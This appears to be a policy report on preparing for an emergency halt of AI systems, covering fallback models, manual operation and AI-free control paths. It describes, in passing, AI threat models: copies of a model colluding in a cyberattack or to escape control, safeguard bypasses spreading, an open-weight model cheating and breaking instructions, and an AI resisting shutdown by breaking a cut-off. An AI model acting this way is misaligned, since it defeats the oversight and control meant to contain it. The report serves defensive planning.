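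The premise that **defenders rely on the AI being halted** has the least evidence. The open letter's signatories said that Fable's skills were "not uniquely good" and that many of them regularly used other models. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, objected that the letter's claims contradicted each other, SC Media reports. He also pointed out that most defenders never had access to Mythos. If other models can do the same work, losing one does little harm. A halt on all hosted frontier models would remove the substitutes too, so June's experience doesn't show how much harm that would do. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, too short a time for many companies to come to depend on it.

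**Fraud increases when defenders are distracted, but it is less clear whether serious break-ins would too.** On the day of the CrowdStrike failure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that criminals were already exploiting the confusion to trick people. On break-ins, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had seen little public evidence of change a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October" followed, along with reports that emergency response teams were under strain. A halt during a month like that would add to those teams' work.

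The argument is sound for a company that relies on hosted models and has nothing to replace them, but much weaker for one protected by local detectors and fixed rules. The sources cover well-known technology companies much better than water utilities or fuel distributors, so planners will have to ask those operators directly.

### Reasons the danger may be smaller

The halted system may itself be the attacker, as at Hugging Face in July, and switching it off then ends the danger from that source. But this works only if the attacker is running on machines the halt can reach. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, mentions reports that in August suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in another Asian country. A US halt might not have affected those tools.

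If a rogue system has already spread, defenders might want another AI to hunt it down. Vermeer found such tools speculative and saw a risk that people would lose control of them too. The tools would also have to be exempt from the halt, so some AI designed to attack other computers would keep running.

Organisations can also disconnect systems that outsiders can reach. Marks & Spencer and UNFI both did this after their cyberattacks and kept supplying food, though at considerable cost. This works only if the organisation can operate without the connection and the halt doesn't need it. A utility could take its customer website offline for a week without much harm, but disconnecting the line it uses to confirm government orders would cut its own control path.

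Older defences, such as installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, separating networks and keeping backups offline, still work against many attacks. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reports that opportunistic attackers were still succeeding with flaws that had been public for years. This depends on organisations having installed the updates and on attackers continuing to choose easy targets. AI tests may also overstate the danger to a well-run network. The simulated networks in AISI's July tests had no active defenders, although AISI strengthened the security measures in its later ones.

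Weaker defences during a halt wouldn't necessarily cause a national catastrophe. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion in damage, which would need to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The main obstacle to such an attack is coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, and weaker defences wouldn't remove it. But GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier.

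Finally, a short halt gives attackers less time, which helps most if they have to start preparing when the halt begins. In an invented example, if a country normally suffers ten serious break-ins a week and a halt doubles the rate, a two-day halt adds about three break-ins and a three-week halt adds 30. GLM-5.3's fastest successful attempt on Firefox took 12 hours, so even an unprepared attacker might get something done in two days. An attacker who had saved up unknown flaws could strike in the first hour, and Stamos told Axios that China was stockpiling such flaws (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

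Defenders can download open-weight models too. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that they can use them to review code, sort vulnerabilities and investigate incidents. If a halt covers only hosted models, a security team with its own server can keep using much the same model as the attackers. The team has to install and test the model before the halt, and the halt order has to allow its use.

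### The safe-fallback proposal

Under a proposal called safe fallback, developers would withdraw a dangerous model and, during the halt, pass its tasks to a weaker one that people have better reason to trust, or to software without AI. Regulators would require developers to plan and test the switch in advance, much as hospitals must have backup power.

The argument for a legal requirement is that developers would probably prepare too little if the choice were theirs. They earn revenue by keeping a model on, while the rest of society would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Their customers may also have no claim against them if a model becomes unavailable. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article, quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let Anthropic suspend a service that the law prohibits without owing customers anything.

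Four kinds of trouble could trigger the switch:

- Models work together to escape or take control.
- A technique for bypassing safeguards, or a hidden flaw, spreads between systems.
- An innocent bug makes a model much worse at its job.
- People misuse a model in a way that is hard to trace and block.

The proposal dates from 2024, before GPT-5 existed, and illustrates the idea with a cyber-defence service. A company uses GPT-5, through OpenAI's hosted service, to watch its network for threats. OpenAI then receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack, so nobody can trust GPT-5 to defend the company. The plan has five steps:

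1. OpenAI sends a fallback notice to every customer that uses GPT-5 for cyber defence.
2. It immediately redirects their requests to GPT-4 and changes the wording of the instructions to suit the older model.
3. OpenAI makes its checks for attempts to bypass safeguards more sensitive, and the company brings in on-call security experts to monitor its network alongside GPT-4.
4. If the threat calls for it, OpenAI moves customers who use GPT-5 for other work as well.
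5. OpenAI brings GPT-5 back after it has stopped the threat, worked out what happened and fixed the cause.

Developers can already switch some requests to a fallback model. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moving every customer at once is harder because the older model needs enough computers to serve them all. Services that can't be interrupted for even a few seconds might need idle AI chips with the fallback model already loaded. Others could wait while the developer frees up chips from the withdrawn model.

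Customers also have to make sure that their software switches away from a suspended model. During the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their suppliers could still send requests to a suspended model, and to keep a record of any substitute they used.

Safe fallback works best while the dangerous model is still on servers its developer controls. It can't stop a copy that has escaped to somebody else's machines. But it could make officials more willing to shut down a whole data centre, because the essential work done there could continue elsewhere.

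### When the weaker model doesn't help

The weaker fallback model may have the same problem. In June, less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had demonstrated how to exploit one of those flaws, and every model that Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If officials had needed to remove that ability, sending customers to an older Claude model would not have done so. A developer should therefore test the fallback for the specific fault before redirecting anyone to it.

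A weaker model can also be untrustworthy. Anyone can run GLM-5.3, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it broke instructions when the security company Irregular tested it. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards on other open-weight models did little to impede its tests. A security team that uses such a model should let it sort alerts but not give it passwords or the power to change settings.

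The fallback may also stop along with the model it replaces. GPT-4 in the example runs on OpenAI's servers, so a halt on all of OpenAI's models would remove both. NEPIC's article suggests using older models where they are good enough, because governments are more likely to switch off the newest ones. That would help in a halt like June's, but not in one that covers every hosted model. A model on the company's own server would keep running in that case, but if the halt covered all machine learning, only a fallback without any AI would work.

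Even if the weaker model is safe and still running, it may not be good enough. In the earlier example, a company has 4,000 alerts, 20 of which are real attacks. Its usual model passes on 400 alerts, including 19 of the attacks. If the fallback is more easily confused and passes on 800, including 16 attacks, the company's nine analysts can still read only 432 of them. Choosing at random, they would find about nine attacks instead of 19. The company could catch more by calling in extra analysts, but not if every other customer of the same service is trying to hire them at the same time.

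Switching to the fallback could also go wrong, because a fallback notice changes how thousands of customers' security software works at once, much as CrowdStrike's update did. After that update failed, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. A developer facing a dangerous model may not have time to do that, but it can test the fallback beforehand by moving a few customers to it for a day every few months and seeing how many alerts their analysts miss.

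## Whether people can take over by hand

A company that loses the AI sorting its security alerts may still have analysts who can read them, but far too few. A plan to "go manual" assumes that there are enough people, that they can still do the job, and that the job is slow enough for a person to do. An operator can test each assumption:

1. **Speed.** Time one person making one decision properly, and compare that with how long the process can wait.
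2. **Numbers.** Count the trained staff who could be at work tonight, and compare that with the number the work needs. Leave out anyone another team is also counting on.
3. **Skill.** Switch the AI off without warning on an ordinary shift, or in a simulator if that is too dangerous, and see how the people on duty cope.

It makes sense to test first whether a job is too fast for people, because hiring and training can't fix that. Speed wasn't a problem for the crews who closed Ukraine's circuit breakers by hand in 2015, because the breakers stayed open until the crews drove out to them.

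### How operators lose practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators tend to lack skill when a plant needs it. The paper is mainly about factories that run continuous processes, such as chemical plants. Their designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

Operators lose manual skills they don't use. When moving a process to a new setting, an operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging, instead of making a few smooth adjustments. Operators' knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too, because they learn it by running the plant. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

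Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been watching an automatic system may need as long, even if they are already in the room. Planners should add this to the time the fallback needs to start.

Operators don't stay in practice by watching the machine. Even motivated people can't closely watch a screen for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Bainbridge suspected in 1983 that automation was working partly because its supervisors had once done the job by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

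A halt is easier for operators than a breakdown in one way, because the plant itself may be working perfectly when the AI stops. If officials can give an hour's notice, operators can use it to learn what the process is doing before they take control.

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that is impractical, they need to practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training also has to cover general ways of solving problems.

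### Measured skill loss

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

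Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Something other than lost skill could explain why the doctors found fewer growths. The clinics' total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the doctors might have been tired or hurried. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and raised the possibility that they had only changed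 their habits.

Another reason for caution is that on days with AI, the clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% from before they introduced it. That gap could be chance, but the workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

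| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. The trial could have missed a modest change, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Other evidence is scarce, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on the question only in the Polish study.

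The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, the first days of a halt would resemble the Polish study and later weeks the Norwegian one, and extra staff would help most at the start. But even when these doctors used AI, they did the examination themselves and the AI pointed things out. People whose AI does the entire job get no such practice and could lose much more skill.

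Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study that tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for an AI shutdown, because the AI now entering control rooms and offices mostly helps with thinking.

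Grid control rooms could measure this too. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes a way to score operators in a simulated control room at a US national laboratory. Researchers compare the steps an operator takes after a fault with the best sequence:

content accuracy = correct steps / (correct steps + extra steps + missed steps)

An operator who takes six correct steps, adds one unnecessary step and misses two scores 6 / 9, or 67%. A separate score measures whether the steps were in the right order. Fallon developed these scores to evaluate training and doesn't report any skill loss. A utility could look for skill loss by giving its operators similar exercises before they get an AI assistant and again a year later with the assistant switched off.

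### Norsk Hydro goes back to paper

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, had to switch to manual operation with almost no warning after a ransomware attack on March 19, 2019. The attack disabled 500 of its servers and 2,700 of its PCs, and the company took its entire network offline, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Although the attack was unrelated to AI, it left many plants without the software that specified what to make.

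The plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, has more than 50,000 dies, the tools that shape the metal, and workers normally use software to find which one an order needs. Staff, led by a manager who had worked there for 25 years, phoned customers and asked them to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts. They printed the orders using old computers from a storeroom, and salespeople in safety gear carried the paper to the machines.

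At other plants, retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back, according to Briggs (2019) in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*. In Magnor, near the Swedish border, pensioners helped print and sort orders.

Eight days after the attack, four of Hydro's five business areas were producing at normal capacity, two of them with more manual work than usual, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, makes shaped aluminium parts and recovered more slowly. It was at 50% of capacity on the first Friday, as AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions business operates at 60% capacity* reports, and at 70% to 80% by the following Wednesday. Its building products unit was still at 20%. By early April, the division's three main units were at about 90%.

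Hydro put the total cost at around 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time, which was painful but survivable for a company of its size. Its chief information officer credited employees who worked overtime and weekends and took on different jobs without complaint. The officer thought such an attack would be "lethal" to a company whose staff were less willing.

Hydro was also lucky in its timing, because in 2019 it could still find retired workers who remembered running a plant on paper. There are fewer of these workers every year, so a company that wants to rely on them should at least keep their contact details and ask them to train younger staff.

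### Counting the people

The number of people needed at any moment is:

people = decisions per hour × minutes per decision / 60

On August 28, 2023, staff at British air traffic control had to prepare flight plans for controllers by hand because the software that normally does this had failed. It had received a plan it couldn't process and shut itself down for safety. The backup ran the same logic on the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. This was conventional software, so an AI halt wouldn't have affected it.

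According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the flight planning software typically handled 700 to 800 flight plans in a busy hour. People at seven terminals could enter about 60 an hour by hand. At that rate, the control centre would have needed about 94 people, each with a terminal, to enter 800 plans an hour. A second centre also had terminals, but its staff had never trained to enter full flight plans.

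The same formula gives very different answers for other jobs. All the figures in this table except those for flight plans are invented.

| Job | Decisions per hour | Minutes each by hand | People at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning fuel tankers | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Entering flight plans | 800 | 7 | 94 |
| Instructing a million home batteries every five minutes | 12 million | 1 | 200,000 |
| Disconnecting a faulty power line within a tenth of a second | 10 | 1 | No number is enough |

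Two dispatchers are enough for the distributor, but instructing the batteries by hand would take 200,000 people, more than anyone could find. The formula gives less than one person for the power line, but even a thousand people couldn't take it over, because nobody can react in a tenth of a second. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail this fast needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it without one if a failure would be unacceptable.

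Extra people also help less when their decisions affect one another. Two dispatchers can agree across a desk on who sends which tanker, but 94 dispatchers form 4,371 pairs (94 × 93 / 2), and any pair might send tankers to the same place. Flight plans are easier to divide among staff, who can enter most of them separately.

NATS, the company that runs Britain's air traffic control, dealt with its shortage by limiting the number of flights. Its system held flight data for the next four hours, which gave it some time, but the data went out of date as flights changed. About two and a half hours after the failure, NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour. It later cut the limit to 60, and then to 30 because staff also had to enter details of aircraft already on their way.

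About three quarters of the day's planned flights still operated, and the failure caused no safety incidents. But it affected more than 700,000 people and cost roughly £75 million to £100 million. Anyone planning a halt should therefore ask how much of a service people can keep running by hand, and decide beforehand who will go without if they can't run all of it.

### Proving it before AI takes over

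Under one proposal, companies that run hazardous plants would have to prove that people can still operate a system before they let AI run it. In a 2022 trial in Japan, an AI system controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Such plants have separate safety equipment that can shut them down without AI. But even a safe shutdown stops production, which matters if the plant makes the chlorine for a city's drinking water.

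To pass, the staff might have to keep the plant within its safety and quality limits for 72 hours with the AI off. The company would also have to settle several things in advance:

- the signs of trouble that require staff to switch the AI off, such as faulty sensor data or erratic adjustments
- who on the shift can do so without asking permission
- how quickly they must have the plant stable, perhaps within 30 minutes
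- which screens, alarms and instructions still work without the AI
- how the AI returns, at first only giving advice while people stay in control

The obvious objection is cost. NATS called it "impractical and uneconomic" to keep enough trained staff on standby to match its software, and a rough calculation supports that. Filling 94 seats around the clock takes about 395 people working 40 hours a week. At an assumed £60,000 each, they would cost about £24 million a year. The software ran for almost five years without causing delays before it failed. Standby staff would have cost nearly £120 million over that time, to prevent a failure that cost £100 million at most.

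That calculation covers one failure lasting a few hours, but a halt could last for weeks. Staff at a chemical plant also don't have to match the AI's speed, because the plant can pass the test at reduced output. If the AI adds $10,000 a day to the plant's profit, a three-day drill without it costs $30,000 plus overtime and any lost production. Many large plants could afford that. The drill could cause an accident, though, so staff should start on a simulator and then take one unit off AI at a time.

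The more serious objection is that passing a test can give false assurance. A company could pass with its best crew on a calm day after a month of rehearsal, and then lose half the crew. People can also misunderstand a familiar safeguard. At NATS, some staff thought the four-hour store of data would delay restrictions until nearly the end of the four hours, but the air traffic team knew restrictions would have to start much earlier.

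Proof that staff can run a plant by hand would be more believable if it came from unannounced drills that include the night shift, and it should expire after a year or after any large staff cut. Regulators should also publish the details, not just a pass or fail. If the record states that five named operators kept the plant at 60% of normal output for 72 hours, people planning an AI shutdown know how much to expect from the plant, and the company can't keep relying on that result after two of the five have left.

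## Building control paths that need no AI

Trained staff can't carry out a halt if the order never reaches them, or if their switches work only through software that needs AI. An AI-free control path carries a decision from the person who makes it to the equipment that has to change, and it keeps working when all the AI covered by the halt is off. Engineers have built similar paths for decades in chemical plants and nuclear reactors to guard against faulty control computers, and much of what they learned applies here.

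### What "AI-free" can mean

A supplier who calls an emergency phone system AI-free could mean any of three things, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. No AI takes part when people use the path. No model routes the call, checks the caller's voice or translates.
2. Nothing the path relies on needs AI either. The exchange's electricity, its generator's diesel and its repair crew all manage without it.
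3. No AI wrote or configured the path's software. People wrote every program and chose every setting.

A halt can break a path that fails either of the first two tests. It can't break one merely because an AI wrote the code, since a finished program keeps running after the AI that wrote it is shut off. The third test guards against a different danger: the AI may have left an unnoticed mistake in the code or, if it is the system officials are trying to stop, a deliberate flaw.

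An operator can check the first strength in an afternoon by blocking every AI service on a test system and using the path from end to end. Checking the second takes longer because reserves can keep a path working after a supply it depends on has failed. An exchange with 48 hours of diesel will pass a one-hour test even if a hosted model schedules its fuel deliveries, so planners also have to trace the dependency map, and they will miss any dependency the map omits.

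For most modern equipment, nobody can check that people wrote all the software. AI now writes much new code, and a finished program doesn't reveal who wrote it. A radio maker could vouch for its own engineers, but the radio also contains an operating system and code libraries from other companies, and all of them send updates. Freezing an old version would preserve its human origin but miss security fixes. Where human origin matters most, planners can use parts with no software, such as a hand switch or a wired relay. Elsewhere they can keep programs short enough for people to read in full, and test what they do.

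A reasonable target is the first two strengths for the whole path and the third for the switch at the end of it.

### Six design steps

1. **Choose the few functions that need such a path.** Cutting power to a dangerous data centre is one. Writing the report afterwards isn't.
2. **Separate the path physically and logically.** It needs its own cables and cabinets, and it shouldn't share logins or programs with the main system. Otherwise one fault or intruder can disable both.
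3. **Keep it simple enough to verify.** A device with three on-off inputs has eight combinations, which an engineer can test before lunch. With 20 inputs there are more than a million.
4. **Give it its own power and communications,** including a way to confirm that the order worked.
5. **Decide what each part does when it fails.** A broken wire will leave the equipment either on or off, and somebody should choose which.
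6. **Control changes.** Two people approve each one, someone records it, and staff test the whole path again afterwards.

### Safety systems in process plants

A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures in range. If it fails, a safety instrumented system takes over, with its own sensors, a logic solver that determines when to act, and final elements such as valves that make the plant safe. IEC (2003), the first edition of the international standard IEC 61511, requires the control system to be independent enough not to compromise the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the standard.

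Several of the standard's other rules would suit a halt. Staff should normally have a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works the valves without going through the logic solver. Once the system shuts the plant down, the plant should normally stay down until somebody resets it. Designers must define the safe state, the response time and the highest acceptable rate of false shutdowns. They must also look for states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas into the same flare. Dozens of data centres leaving the grid at once would pose the same problem.

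Plants don't all separate the two systems equally. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, distinguishes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the control and safety systems share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineers' workstation |
| Common | The logic solver itself |

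The group called air gaps a "legacy concept" and found that integrated systems are becoming more common, but warned that cyber risk rises with integration. Full separation requires a second set of hardware and software tools. Even integrated plants should keep separate safety documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers. It is hard to say how many accidents these measures have prevented, because when a plant shuts down safely, we can't know what would have happened without them.

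A 2017 attack showed how a plant can lose much of the benefit of a separate safety system. Malware called TRITON targeted the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network, against standard practice, and someone had left the key switch on a controller in programming mode.

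### Hard-wired backups in nuclear reactors

Some reactors have a backup with no computer in it. EDF and AREVA, the designers of the Hinkley Point C power station under construction in England, originally proposed software for all of the station's control and safety systems. According to ONR (2024), a review by Britain's nuclear regulator, the two technologies involved came from the same company, so the same hidden bug might have disabled both. French and Finnish regulators raised the same objection. The British regulator suggested a hard-wired backup, which works through fixed circuits, and the designers added one.

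In June 1989, a minister told Parliament that Britain's Sizewell B reactor would pair computer-based protection with a non-computerised secondary system (Hansard, 1989). IAEA's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018) says designers often add such a backup where one fault could defeat a digital protection system. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has accepted a hardware-based secondary system in a more recent reactor design.

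According to EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report*, the backup can shut down the reactor, start some emergency equipment and keep the plant stable until the computers recover. It has four copies of its automatic functions in separate parts of the plant, each with two power supplies. Different organisations design its power modules and those of the main protection system, which makes a shared mistake less likely. The backup sends its status to the main computers over a one-way link, so operators can monitor it during normal operation without giving an intruder a route back into it. Tests cover the whole path from sensor to equipment, but staff block the final signal where moving the equipment would disturb a running reactor.

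ONR says the backup made it possible to prove the plant's reliability claims. It has since become valuable against cyberattack too, which ONR thinks would justify it on its own. The backup required a lot of design and testing work, plus building space and cooling, and it took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated. ONR doesn't say how much it cost, but puts the extra concrete from the control and ventilation changes together at under 2% of the total for the main civil works. ONR was answering press reports that blamed the regulator for the project's costs, so it had reason to stress the small numbers. But the companies never argued that the backup's cost was grossly out of proportion to its benefit, an argument that could have excused them from building it.

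Flamanville 3 in France was further along when the regulators objected, so its designers duplicated some functions between the two existing systems instead. In Finland, Olkiluoto 3 was about seven years late by 2014. *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System* (Dalton, 2014) lists verifying the paperwork for its all-digital control system among the causes. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture* adds that the regulator still wanted more evidence that the digital and backup systems were independent. The digital system would have needed verifying even without the backup.

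### Cyber-informed engineering and the grid's spare tyre

A reactor's designers can draw in a backup before anyone pours concrete, but most utilities have to start from equipment they already own. Idaho National Laboratory developed a method for them called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled attacker will get into the network, and looks for ways to prevent the worst physical results anyway. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, gives the four steps:

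1. Choose the operations that must not fail.
2. Map what they depend on.
3. Work out how an attacker would reach them.
4. Remove or disrupt that digital route.

Someone planning a halt can follow the same steps, treating the AI's shutdown rather than an attacker as the cause of failure. The method's main advantage is that it narrows down what needs a backup. When the laboratory studied a large gas company's thousands of miles of pipeline for ways to cut off fuel to power stations, it narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. A company can afford hand-operated backups at so few sites.

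The work began in 2016 with $300,000 of the laboratory's own money and has received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018. With this money, the laboratory has carried out more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and defence sites. It says its first trial, at Florida Power and Light, fundamentally changed how the company operated its digital systems, but it gives no count of attacks stopped. Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States*, from November 2025, applies the approach to state energy planning and grants.

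Congress also tried to encourage analogue and manual backups directly. The 2015 attack in Ukraine, where crews closed breakers by hand, partly inspired the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act (Office of Senator Heinrich, *Heinrich Renews Push to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber Attacks*). The U.S. Senate committee's report describes a two-year pilot in the national laboratories that energy companies could join voluntarily. ExecutiveGov put the proposed budget at $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group. Security Today (2019) reported that experts were divided and that some expected a return to manual operation to be costly and inefficient.

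The programme became law as Section 5726 of the defence act for 2020 and produced mostly guidance. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists a national engineering strategy, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a reference design for electricity control systems and 20 categories of vulnerability. It lists no analogue device tried on a working grid, and it describes the final report as "coming soon". The bill's figures don't show how much the department spent.

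Grid companies have done more practical work on their own. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), a study by a forum of transmission companies, considered what would happen if several regions lost all their control software for several days. It called the backup for this situation a "spare tire", and surveyed companies on which of 11 capabilities they would need most. The companies ranked voice communications with outsiders and with their own staff in the top two places, and forecasts of demand and wind last. That is encouraging, because the grid uses machine learning most in forecasting. But the study warned that crews couldn't keep up manual operation indefinitely, partly because the same people would be needed to repair the software.

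FERC and NERC (2017) found that all the companies in a joint study could still carry out their grid restoration plans without control software. More recently, Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes how US utilities are developing strategies for running the grid with no digital layer. These rely partly on pistol-grip handles, the mechanical switches that let a worker at a substation open or close a circuit. Many substations already have these switches, so keeping them may be the cheapest way for a utility to have a control path that needs no AI.

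### From the duty officer to the breaker

The site and times in the following design are invented. A dangerous model is running in a 300 MW data centre, and the operator won't stop it. A national duty officer with the legal authority to cut the site's power orders it off. One crew goes to the substation that supplies the site, and another goes to the data centre to stop its generators and batteries from supplying backup power.

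| Component | Job | Fallback | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | Gives the order, with a one-time code from a paper list | Deputy in another city with a separate list | Nobody sends an order, and the power stays on |
| Voice link | Dedicated line to the grid control room | Satellite phone, then high-frequency radio | Both ends switch to the next link after five minutes |
| Grid operator | Checks the code and the local voltage, then instructs the utility | Backup control room | The officer calls the utility directly |
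| Data centre crew | Locks the generators off and prepares to disconnect the batteries | Second crew from another depot | The breaker stays closed until a deadline, then opens anyway |
| Substation crew | Opens the breaker with its hand switch | Mechanical release on the breaker | The breaker stays closed |
| Breaker | Cuts the grid supply | Another breaker further up the line | It stays in its last position, and the crew goes to the next one |
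| Confirmation | Crews read the breaker's pointer and the power meter, and check that the servers are off | A driver carries the message | The officer assumes the AI is still running |

Every spoken order uses three-part communication, which ERCOT (2023) requires in Texas grid emergencies. The officer gives the order, the operator repeats it, and the officer confirms the repetition is correct. The crews also report how many megawatts were disconnected. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, from the regional reliability body MRO, describes the same check for orders to disconnect customers, although many utilities carry out those orders through control software.

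Checking the code takes five minutes, checking the voltage ten, driving 45, securing the backup power 15 and opening the breaker five. The total is 80 minutes, or 35 if crews are already in place.

Small details can defeat this design. The data centre's electronic door locks may depend on servers in the building, so the crew needs a metal key. The hand switch may need the substation's battery, which is why the table includes a mechanical release. Automatic equipment might close the breaker again, so the crew padlocks it open. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that restarting large energy systems after an emergency shutdown should require two people to prove their identity physically. The breaker could therefore have two padlocks, with a different person holding each key.

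Fallbacks make a control path much more reliable, as long as they are independent. If a path has six links and each works 98% of the time, the whole path works 0.98⁶, or about 89%, of the time. If every link also has an equally reliable and independent fallback, that rises to 99.8%. But if a single fault disables both the main phone line and its fallback 5% of the time, the path works at most 95% of the time, however reliable the other links are.

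### On or off when the path fails

In an energise-to-trip design, the breaker opens only when it receives a signal, so a failure usually leaves the data centre running. The alternative, de-energise-to-trip, keeps the breaker closed only while a permission signal keeps arriving, and the breaker opens when the signal stops.

Gruetzemacher uses "circuit breaker" for any automatic cut-off that people set up in advance, such as the rules that suspend share trading in a crash. Gruetzemacher argues that if someone compromises the mechanism, its default should be "disconnection, not continued operation". Otherwise, an AI could keep itself running by breaking the cut-off.

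If the same rule governed a hospital's power supply, a loose wire could kill patients. Gruetzemacher considers automatic cut-offs generally unsuitable for widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do so much harm, and notes that losing power could directly affect life-support equipment.

A planner can compare the two defaults for each piece of equipment. Disconnection is better if:

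false cuts per year × harm of each < yearly chance that the path fails when a halt needs it × harm of the AI staying on

Suppose a hall of AI servers disconnects whenever its control path fails, and faults would cause this twice a year at $2 million a time, or $4 million a year. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the path fails during a real emergency, and an AI left running would then do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss from staying on is $10 million, so the hall should disconnect. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is only $1 million, and the hall should stay on. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the chance of failure in an emergency is probably higher than ordinary fault records suggest, because a hostile AI or its human allies would attack the path when officials needed it.

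Cutting a hospital's power stops no frontier model, so even a very high estimate of AI risk doesn't justify making that the default. If a hospital and a data centre share a breaker, the planner should give them separate ones before debating whether a failure should leave the power on or off.

| Equipment | If the control signal disappears | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of AI servers | Disconnect after a delay | Alarm, and a different delay at each site |
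| Ordinary servers in the same building | Stay on | Separate breaker |
| Hospital supply | Stay on | Alarm, and staff who can switch by hand |
| Grid substation | Hold the last position | Crew with a hand switch |
| AI that adjusts a drug pump | Fixed dose within safe limits | Alarm at the bedside |

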